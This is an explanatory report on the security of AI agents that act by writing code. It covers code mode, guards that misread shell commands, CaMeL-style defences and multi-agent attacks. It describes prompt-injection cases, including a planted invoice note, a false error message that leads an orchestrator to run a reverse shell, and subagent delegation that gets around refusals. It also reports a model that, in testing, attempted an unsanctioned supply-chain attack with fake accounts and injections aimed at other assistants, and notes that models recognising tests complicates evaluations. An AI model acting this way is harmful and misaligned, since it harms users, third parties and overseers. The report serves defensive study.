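{"name": "get_bank_details", "arguments": {"supplier": "Harlow Print"}}
{"name": "send_payment", "arguments": {"account": "20417733", "amount": 310}}
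```

The model copies the account number and the amount from the earlier results into the third call. With a code action, the model writes one short program, and the interpreter carries the values from line to line:

```python
invoice = get_invoice(supplier="Harlow Print")
bank = get_bank_details(supplier="Harlow Print")
send_payment(account=bank["account"], amount=invoice["total"])
```

A checker that has to approve these actions has different information in each case.

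| Can the checker tell... | Each tool call, before it runs | The program, before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| which tool the agent will use? | Yes | Yes here, but code can also disguise a name |
| the exact account and amount? | Yes | No, they don't exist yet |
| where the account number came from? | No, the model copied it | Yes, from the bank details |
| what the agent will do next? | No | Yes, to the end of the program |
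| the limits of what could happen? | Yes, whatever the named tool does | Only if it knows what the interpreter allows |

Now suppose the invoice contains a planted note claiming that Harlow Print has changed banks. With tool calls, the model reads the note before it fills in the payment, so it may enter the attacker's account. The checker would find a valid account number and a plausible amount. The program takes the account from the bank details whatever the invoice contains, because the model wrote the line that does this before reading the invoice.

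Code alone doesn't give this protection, because most agents that write code run one program, read its output and then write another. If the first program prints the invoice, the model reads the note before it writes the code that makes the payment, just as it would with tool calls.

### Why developers let models write code

Wang, Chen and colleagues popularised the approach under the name CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). Every action is a piece of Python, and the model receives the output or error message before it writes the next piece. They argued that models have seen far more code than tool calls in training, and that one program can loop over many inputs or pass a result from one tool to another. Python also has packages for most jobs, so developers don't have to build a tool for each.

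"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared agents that act by writing code with agents that write their actions in JSON or plain text. It tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code than with either alternative.

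Code gives newer models a smaller and less consistent advantage. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with JSON on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 entries from a standard function-calling benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of the models, by as much as 10.6 percentage points for two GPT-5.6 models. Yet the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, 77.0% against 78.6%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost about 20 to 27 points because they wrote `\n` where a script needed a real line break, which made the scripts crash. Without those three models, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

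Code helped some models most when a task needed many calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call on tasks that needed up to 70, but failed every task that needed 100. It completed those tasks with code. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 calls in JSON. On chains of dependent calls, Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. The tools only returned their own arguments, so the study measured whether models could write the right calls, not whether they could finish real work.

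Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, did test agents on real work. They replaced the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with one, `execute_code`, and gave the agents 93 computation tasks and 100 that involved changing existing software. Pass rates stayed within three points of those with other sets of tools. The table shows how the cost changed compared with the cheapest alternative.

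| Agent | Computation | Changing software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 24.6% lower | 14.4% higher (not significant) |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 6.7% lower (not significant) | 19.9% lower |

Claude Code normally has a tool for editing files. Without it, the model had to write a script for every edit, which used more output. The restricted agent had fewer tools but could still do anything the removed ones did, because `execute_code` runs both Python and shell commands.

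Together, the two 2026 studies suggest that developers now choose code mainly to lower costs and to handle tasks with many calls. A developer who prefers fixed tools for security probably gives up little on a short task.

### Code mode

The argument that writing code saves tokens is strongest for agents with many MCP connections. Such an agent usually has every connected tool's definition in its context, whether or not it needs them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (4 November 2025, according to Willison, 2025) proposes presenting the tools as code files that the agent opens when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

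Code can also keep results out of the model's context. If a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a sales database, ordinary tool calls pass the transcript through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. A program can move it directly. This also improves security, because an instruction planted in the transcript can't influence a model that never reads it. But Anthropic warns that running generated code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need to the same degree.

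The web infrastructure company Cloudflare had published a similar design in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe an agent whose only tool runs TypeScript in an isolate, a small, separate JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds. The code has no internet access and can call only the functions that represent the connected MCP servers. Each call goes back to the agent's own program, which holds the API keys and adds them to the request. Varda and Pai conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks a key. A hostile program could still use a key by calling any function that the key authorises.

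A later Cloudflare server covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Carey writes in *Code Mode* that describing these two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, while listing every operation as a tool would take 1.17 million. Users choose which permissions to grant when they connect, which limits what the generated code can do if the agent is misled. Carey also notes that a shell gives an agent a much broader attack surface than an isolate does.

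Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) extends the method to portals, which combine several MCP servers at one address. Code mode is on by default there, so a company can switch from typed calls to generated code without anyone deciding to.

### What becomes harder to control

In *DADL*, Dunkel (2026) describes a system much like Cloudflare's and acknowledges its drawbacks. DADL is a file format for describing web services to agents. A shared server reads the files and gives the model two tools, one for search and one that runs JavaScript. This reduces the number of tokens needed to describe 1,833 tools from about 142,000 to 1,000.

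One drawback of agents that act by writing code is that checking their actions requires analyzing code. A gateway or an approval prompt can compare a typed tool call with a fixed schema, but for a program it has to work out what the code will do. Unless existing logs and prompts are changed, they show only that the agent used `execute`, so a person has almost no information about what they are approving.

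When an agent acts by writing code, an attacker who controls what the model writes through prompt injection can also supply a whole sequence of operations, with loops and conditions, in a single action. The server still checks whether the user may perform each operation, but the attacker can combine operations in many more ways, and there is no pause between steps in which someone might notice.

Permissions tied to tool names also stop working. With fixed tools, a company could let its agent list code repositories but not delete them. In code mode, the software connecting to the server can allow or refuse only `search` and `execute`, and allowing `execute` permits both listing and deleting.

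Dunkel's remedy is to check permissions inside the server. Each operation has a label such as "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous", and the server checks every call a program makes against the user's role before sending the request. A program that makes 20 permitted reads and then attempts a forbidden deletion fails at the deletion. The server also limits how long a program can run and how many calls it can make. This restores most of the lost control if the labels are right. People have to write the labels because the type of web request doesn't reliably show what an operation does. Some services, for example, run searches using the request type normally meant for changes.

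Checking each call on its own can't catch harm that comes from combining calls. An agent may be allowed both to read the customer list and to post a message, but together these actions can leak the list. Agents with fixed tools have the same weakness, though they have to make the two requests separately.

All this assumes that the code can act only through the server's functions. Dunkel leaves open how well the JavaScript sandbox withstands hostile code. An ordinary Python interpreter doesn't confine the code at all. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) adds that generated programs can put a tool's output directly into code that runs, which bypasses the usual validation of arguments.

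Some systems therefore combine several restrictions. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent test environment that rejects forbidden imports before the code runs, intercepts dangerous system calls while it runs, and limits its memory, time and output. Researchers repeatedly bypassed checks like the first in PALChain, so the other two matter more.

### Guards that misread shell commands

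Many developers also add a guard, a model or program that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. Most guards were trained on typed calls, and researchers have mostly tested them on typed calls too. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests whether a guard makes the same decision when an agent writes the same action as code instead of a typed call.

The researchers took 1,938 recorded steps from two collections, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In AgentDojo, the danger comes from instructions planted in material the agent reads. In AgentHarm, the user's own request is often malicious. Each step includes the request, the history and one proposed action, labeled safe or unsafe. A program rewrote the action as a Python call and as a shell command, leaving everything else unchanged. It then converted each version back and confirmed that the tool and arguments were identical.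 Apart from random variation, any change in a guard's verdict therefore came from how the action was written. To measure that variation, the researchers also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding a space.

The study reports results for eleven guards, counting Gemini 3.8 Flash twice because it was tested with and without the user's request. The table shows how often seven of them wrongly blocked safe actions in AgentDojo. The first five are models trained specifically to check agents.

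| Guard | Safe actions blocked in JSON | Change in Python (points) | Change in shell (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The frontier models, Claude and Gemini, blocked safe and unsafe actions at nearly the same rates in shell form, with no rate changing by more than 3.4 percentage points on either collection. But four of the five specialised guards blocked a larger share of safe actions in shell form, with increases of 21 to 47 points. On a third collection, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark, the share of safe actions TS-Guard blocked rose by 38 points.

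TS-Guard also caught more of the harmful actions in shell form, by 6.6 points, so this result doesn't show that attackers can get past a guard by using the shell. The guard was worse at telling safe actions from harmful ones in that form, and blocked more of both. Even so, a guard that stops nearly a third of legitimate commands is a security problem, because developers are likely to switch it off.

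AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron are weaker evidence than TS-Guard and StepGuard, because they were built to assess plans or whole histories and performed poorly on single steps even in JSON. Of the two guards built for single steps, TS-Guard changed a great deal and StepGuard hardly changed. StepGuard's training included different actions in the same context, which might explain its stability, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the cause.

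They also removed the agent's explanation of what it was about to do. Most guards that normally received the explanation changed some verdicts, but not all in the same direction. Claude wrongly blocked fewer safe actions in AgentDojo, where the explanations had repeated the planted instructions. Llama 4 Maverick and AgentDoG wrongly blocked more. On AgentHarm, removing the explanation lowered the share of harmful actions Gemini caught by 4.4 percentage points, but only when Gemini also lacked the user's request. A guard may therefore rely partly on the agent's stated intentions, which an attacker can influence by misleading the agent.

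### A parser in front of the guard

The simplest remedy is to convert the command back into a typed call before the guard receives it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's parser does this in about forty lines. For example, it would turn this shell command into the `send_payment` call from the first example:

```bash
send_payment --account 20417733 --amount 310
```

The guard then receives its usual input and gives its usual verdict, apart from random variation, so the problem disappears for every action in the test.

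The parser works because each command in the test contains one known tool with its values written out. A real agent may write a loop, or calculate an account number from earlier results. No parser can convert that into a single typed call before the code runs, because the values don't exist yet. Shell commands can also contain pipes, variables and other commands. The researchers state that the parser is not a defence for arbitrary code. The guards' results have the same limit, since even the frontier models only had to recognise one plain call at a time.

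Code mode can avoid part of this problem. When code running in Cloudflare's isolate calls a tool, the agent's own program receives the tool's name and actual arguments. A guard could check the call at that point, in the format it is built to read, no matter how complicated the code that produced it. But earlier calls may already have taken effect, so blocking a later one could leave the task half done.

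### How CaMeL uses code as a defence

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, has the model write code specifically to make an agent easier to control. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. Applied to the Harlow Print payment, with an invoice that arrives as ordinary text, it would work as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the clerk's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the invoice.
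2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the plan line by line and calls the tools that fetch the invoice and the bank details.
3. The plan needs the total from the invoice, so the interpreter sends the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the type the plan asked for, here a number.
4. The interpreter tags the total with its source and with who may read it. The account number has its own tags, which show that it came from the bank details.
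5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that a developer wrote for that tool. The policy receives the arguments with their tags and allows or refuses the call. It could require, for example, that every account number come from the company's own records.

A planted note in the invoice might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong total. The note can't add a second payment or change the account, because the plan fixes both. Separating the two models protects the sequence of actions, and the tags and policies protect the data those actions use. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the account number from the invoice, the policy would block the payment.

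The policy would also refuse it for an honest invoice, because the tags record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. This is one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

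Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. The plan was wrong in 22 of the others, which a stronger model might fix. But CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 tasks. The researchers did not run the same model without CaMeL, so the results don't show how many of the remaining tasks it would otherwise have completed.

CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. Tallam and Miller point out that it trusts the user's request completely, so a user who pastes in an attacker's text gives that text authority over the plan. CaMeL can leak information indirectly too. If a plan repeats a web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though it is never sent. Developers must write and maintain a policy for every tool, and running two models adds delay and expense.

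Other researchers build the permissions into the programming language. Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have agents write in Scala, whose compiler can reject a program that uses a resource it hasn't received. They report no significant loss in task performance. *LACUNA* (2026) similarly treats the variables available at each point in a program as the agent's permissions there. If the developer doesn't supply a variable for sending payments, code that tries to send a payment won't compile. Such a permission is more precise than approval for `execute`, and it applies however the model arranges its loops.

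### What decides the trade-off

The choice between writing code and using fixed tools depends most on what the code can reach besides its tools. A coding agent has to build and test software, so it needs something close to a shell even if its other actions use fixed tools. Replacing a few of its shell commands with typed tools would make those commands easier to review but wouldn't greatly reduce what an attacker could do. Most of the protection has to come from restricting the machine that runs the commands.

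An agent with a few narrow tools gains little from writing code. Velida's health chatbot has twelve read-only tools, so writing code would save it few tokens and add an interpreter that somebody has to secure. Typed calls are safer there, but they still depend on the software that handles them. A flawed parser in vLLM, for example, ran arguments through `eval`.

For an agent connected to hundreds of operations, code can be as controllable as typed calls if the interpreter gives the code no files, network or credentials of its own, and something outside the interpreter checks each call with its actual arguments. Without that check, approving `execute` approves every operation at once.

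Code can be safer than typed calls when the model can plan the task before it reads anything an attacker could have written. It can do this when paying an invoice from the company's own bank records, but usually not when fixing a bug from a stranger's report, because it has to read the report to know what to change. A CaMeL-style rule against running anything derived from the report would block much of the legitimate work, and relaxing the rule would let the stranger's text influence what runs.

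## What happens when one agent runs code that another supplied?

The agent that runs the code usually can't tell where the code came from, so an attacker who misleads one agent can get another to run code. Developers often give the agent that reads web pages no tools for running anything, but this protects very little if that agent's output can lead another agent to open a terminal.

### How agents divide the work

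In a typical team of agents, one called the orchestrator splits the user's request into steps and assigns them to the others. One agent reads files or web pages, another writes code, and an executor runs the code. The executor may be a model with a terminal or an ordinary program that runs whatever it receives.

Unit 42 built an investment assistant whose orchestrator sent news questions to an agent with a web reader and portfolio questions to an agent with a code interpreter. Users could talk only to the orchestrator, but a malicious user could get it to forward a request to the code interpreter and use that to read credential files that the interpreter could access. Unit 42 tried the same attacks on two versions of the assistant, one built with the CrewAI framework and the other with AutoGen, and blamed the application's design rather than either framework.

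An executor tends to trust other agents' messages because delegation depends on it. The request usually arrives where a user's instruction would, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers don't generally train models to question a user's authority. The executor also sees less than the other agents. If the orchestrator reads a suspicious web page and then asks the executor to run a script, the executor may receive the script without the page. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a compromised research agent that reports that a security assessment is complete and that something is safe to execute. The next agent can't tell whether anyone made the assessment.

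### The confused deputy

An executor that runs an attacker's code at another agent's request is a confused deputy. The NCSC uses the same term for models misled by prompt injection. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user told the compiler to save some output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to check on whose behalf it was using that permission.

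*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent can lead another to do something the user never authorised. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The finance agent then makes the payment with its own valid credentials. Checking which agent is calling doesn't help the payment service catch this, because the finance agent is allowed to make payments.

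### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, used the same weakness to run code. They call the attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what it does. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file saved from an email:

1. The orchestrator asks the file reader to open the file.
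2. The reader returns the text, which begins with a false error message. It claims that the system has denied access and that the only way to view the file is to run it as a Python program. The rest of the file is Python code.
3. The orchestrator treats the message as a report that the step failed, and looks for another way to finish the task.
4. The orchestrator tells the executor to run the file, which opens a reverse shell to the attacker's machine.

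The file reader worked correctly. The error message was part of the file's contents, but the orchestrator treated it as a report about the attempt to open the file.

The researchers tested three frameworks. In AutoGen they tried three ways of coordinating the agents: Magentic-One, an orchestrator that keeps a record of tasks and progress; Selector, an orchestrator without that record; and Round-Robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. They ran CrewAI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT with its Data Interpreter. In the main test, a web page led the system to download a malicious file. The researchers ran each combination of three error messages and two wordings of the user's request ten times. The table shows how often the attacker's code would have run. The last column gives the rate for three older prompt injection templates.

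| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average | Older injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | – |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

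The paper's main result is a success rate of 45% to 64%, averaged across models. However, the three AutoGen averages match the model figures for another test, in which the malicious file was already on the user's machine, rather than the figures beside them. The paper appears to have swapped the two sets of averages. Averages recalculated from the individual model figures range from 49% to 77%.

Triedman and colleagues argue that this is a new kind of attack because the older injections failed. Many researchers would still call it indirect prompt injection, since the model takes an instruction from a file. The attacks may differ mostly in what the model is told to do. Older templates typically tell it to ignore its instructions or do something else first, while the false error offers a way to finish the user's task.

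The success rate also depended on how the text arrived. In AutoGen, attacks succeeded only 19% to 22% of the time when one page contained both the message and the code, and 27% to 36% when the text was in a screenshot. The Round-Robin results show that fixing the order of the agents doesn't prevent the attack, because the executor still gets a turn.

### When one agent refused

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for a reverse shell, it refused 72% of the time and never ran one. Yet the web page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with the same model. The researchers also describe cases in which an agent recognised the danger and the system ran harmful code anyway.

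In CrewAI, an orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It created a harmless dummy file and read that, then noticed this wasn't the file the user wanted. It went back to the original file and ran the attacker's code.

In AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell, and the executor ran it even though a comment in the code warned that it was dangerous and that nobody should run it.

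The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the cases show why one agent's refusal can be weak protection. An orchestrator built to work around failures can treat a refusal as another failed step. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success, so the orchestrator had the code run. A refusal, like the warning that Claude Code passed on only as advice, protects the system only if the surrounding program enforces it on every agent.

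### Whether newer systems are safer

No one appears to have repeated these tests on the three frameworks with 2026 models. Later studies used different systems, and most found the same weakness.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models available in mid-2025. One agent read a document containing a hidden command to run malware and passed the command to a second agent with a terminal. All 18 models ran the malware in at least one of up to 18 attempts. Three of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never ran it when the same agent read the document and had the terminal. The researchers conclude that models trust other agents more than people. But the second agent saw only the command, not the suspicious document it came from, so the experiment doesn't isolate trust in other agents as the cause.

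*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Vendors train models to give more weight to a user's messages than to text returned by a tool. When a coding agent delegates a task to a subagent, the program around the model presents the task as a user message, even if the words came from a stranger's file. In one test of Codex running GPT-5.5, a project file contained a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor. The main agent refused, but when it passed the same request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

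The researchers tried this on six coding agents with 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or giving an attacker remote access. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal and did not hide the malicious code. The table shows the results for runs with no approval step.

| Agent and model | Goals reached by ordinary injection | Goals reached by delegation | Delegation success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
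| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 13 | 62% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 | 65% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 | 72% |

The attack also reached all 13 goals on the three agents that could use a guard model to approve or block actions. In one case the guard correctly rated an action as high risk, then approved it because the user seemed to have asked for it. Several of the agents had the same flaw in how they handled saved goals and scheduled tasks, because the program later presents the stored text as a user message.

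Attackers can also still manipulate coding agents with false error messages. *CARI* (2026) reports a 94.8% success rate for attacks in which a development component that an attacker controlled returned misleading diagnostics. Identical text was much more effective as a response to something the agent had just done than when it appeared elsewhere. Warnings in the prompt either helped little or made the agents refuse too many legitimate tasks.

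*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo's tasks and attacks for teams of agents. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% against GPT-5.5. These were fixed attacks written for single agents, and the researchers warn against reading the zero as general immunity. He and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on every attempt. Newer models resist familiar injections far better, but this resistance doesn't carry over reliably to requests that another agent delivers.

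### Adding a reviewer to a coding team

Agents can review code before running it, as software teams normally do. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) tested this kind of review on 164 short Python problems in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*. They assumed an attacker could alter the code after the coding agent wrote it. The attacker added a function that would send a password file to an outside address, and the attack counted as successful if that function was still in the final code.

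With GPT-4.1-mini and an attacker who altered every draft, a coder and tester let the extra function through every time. The tester checked whether the code solved the problem, and the function didn't interfere with that. Adding a reviewer cut the rate to 6.7%, even though the reviewer's instructions mentioned correctness and not security. But with two small open models, the same arrangement let the function through about 95% of the time. Adding the reviewer also raised the number of model calls under attack from 350 to 1,153.

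A security agent that checked only the final code did better, stopping the basic attack completely with GPT-4.1-mini. It added one call per problem and wrongly rejected less than 1% of clean code. The researchers then added misleading comments to the code. Comments falsely claiming that the malicious lines were inactive raised the attack's success rate to 43%, and a comment containing mislabelled examples of safe and unsafe code raised it to 72%. The models were small and each problem needed only one function, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. Removing comments before the review would have defeated these tricks, though an attacker could try putting similar text in variable names.

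### Carrying the origin with the code

A reviewer has to judge code by reading it. A different approach is to record where the code and the request to run it came from, and to limit what they can do accordingly. The record might look like this when the orchestrator asks for the downloaded file to be run:

```json
{
  "action": "run_python",
  "file": "report.txt",
  "file_came_from": ["forum.example"],
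  "request_influenced_by": ["user", "forum.example"]
}
```

The source of the code and the source of the request to run it need separate fields because either can be hostile. For example, a stranger's web page might lead the orchestrator to run the company's own script for deleting old data. The surrounding program has to fill in the fields, since a misled model could leave out the web page.

The executor should check the code immediately before running it. The agent that sent the code may already have been misled, and a check by that agent wouldn't cover changes made in transit. The executor should then give the code no more authority than its least trusted source warrants. Here that source is the web page, so the executor could refuse the file or run it without credentials or network access.

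Rules about which agents may call each other are simpler but easier to get around. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a search agent that couldn't unlock a door itself but could message a smart-lock agent that could. The paper proposes mandatory access control, a set of system-wide rules that the agents can't change. A rule against messages from the search agent to the lock agent would stop this attack. It wouldn't stop the false error message, because that message passes from the reader to the orchestrator and then to the executor, and both steps are normal. *SafeFlow* (2026) therefore copies labels from message to message, and a model can't remove a label by explaining why something is safe. It also blocks untrusted content from reaching the agent that plans the work.

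Multi-CaMeL, the defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before any untrusted text can influence them. If each agent only has its own CaMeL protection, one agent may treat a web page as untrusted data but copy part of it into an instruction for another agent, which treats the whole instruction as trusted. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL.

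This stops data from becoming an instruction to another agent. But if the plan includes running a downloaded file, an attacker can control what happens through the file's contents without changing the plan. To prevent this, the executor would need a policy on where code comes from, and the experiments used no such policies.

### What the repair costs

Tracking origins is imprecise because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output. The cautious solution is to label everything an agent produces after it reads untrusted text, but the labels then spread until they block ordinary work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread with labels for sensitive data in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Labels for untrusted data would spread in the same way. Teams that routed messages through a central orchestrator,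 the usual design, had a larger share of labelled tool calls than teams whose agents communicated directly. The difference was about five percentage points with five agents and a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread.

Separating instructions from data also makes agents less flexible. In a test of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures happened because an agent had to plan before seeing any results and then couldn't add a step it turned out to need.

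Checking at the executor takes the least computing time if the check is a fixed rule, but a rule based only on origin can't distinguish a website's genuine installation instructions from a false error message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests looser rules for documentation or code that a known maintainer has signed. This would allow more legitimate tasks, but someone has to decide which maintainers to trust, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the same privileges.

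Limiting an agent's authority to that of its least trusted source restricts the agent most. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a version in which an agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted data but can no longer use them to write to trusted destinations. An agent that read a stranger's bug report could still test a fix in isolation, but couldn't publish it with the company's credentials. A person or a separate trusted process would have to review the fix first, which reduces the time saved by using an agent.

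Some tasks don't require this trade-off. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, the user asked only to see the contents of a file or web page, which needs no executor. Giving the orchestrator an executor only when the user's own request required running code would have blocked those attacks without making the task harder.

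## How often do models agree to run risky or harmful code?

In one set of scenarios from 2026, models attempted an attack in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Rates above 70% were common in tests of older models. The attacks in earlier sections mostly hid the harm, or its source, from the model. In the tests below, the user openly asks for something harmful, or the model takes a harmful step on its own while working on a permitted task.

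### Refusing, failing and succeeding

An agent given a harmful request in a test can refuse, try and fail, or succeed. The refusal rate counts the first outcome and the attack success rate counts the third, so the two add up to 100% only if the agent never tries and fails. For example, an agent that refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and completes the other 30 has the same 30% attack success rate as one that refuses none, completes 30 and fails at the other 70. But the second agent tried to carry out every request, so its attack success rate will probably rise when its developer switches to a better model.

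Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to complete partly written malicious programs. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agent complied with 98% of the requests. A second model judged the result harmful in 88% of cases, but the code was free of syntax errors in only 41% and ran to the end without errors in 7%. Saha and colleagues call the 88% the attack success rate, but counting only working programs would give a rate of 7% for the same runs.

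### Attacks that nobody asked for

The newest evidence comes from a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In one run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change, and wrote a prompt injection aimed at other coding assistants.

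AISI discovered the attempt after its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

AISI had also turned off the cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. As a trusted tester, it can do this to see what a model will attempt, but the public doesn't get models without these filters. The rates below therefore show how often a model tried to attack, not how often an attack would get past the safeguards in a finished product.

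In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the incident was a one-off. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with a security challenge, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Software simulated the result of every command, so no command ran on a real computer. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

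| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
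| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 agree to run risky or harmful code much less often, but OpenAI's rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase in September.

The two zeros also have different causes. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on an outsider, but GPT-5.5 sometimes did. When GPT-5.5 stopped, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, like those Mythos 5 met when it could not open a GitHub account. GPT-5.5 might well have attacked in an easier environment.

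The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall in rates comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

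A model may also attack more freely if it recognises a simulation and concludes that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the challenge's rules, whether or not the targets were real.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

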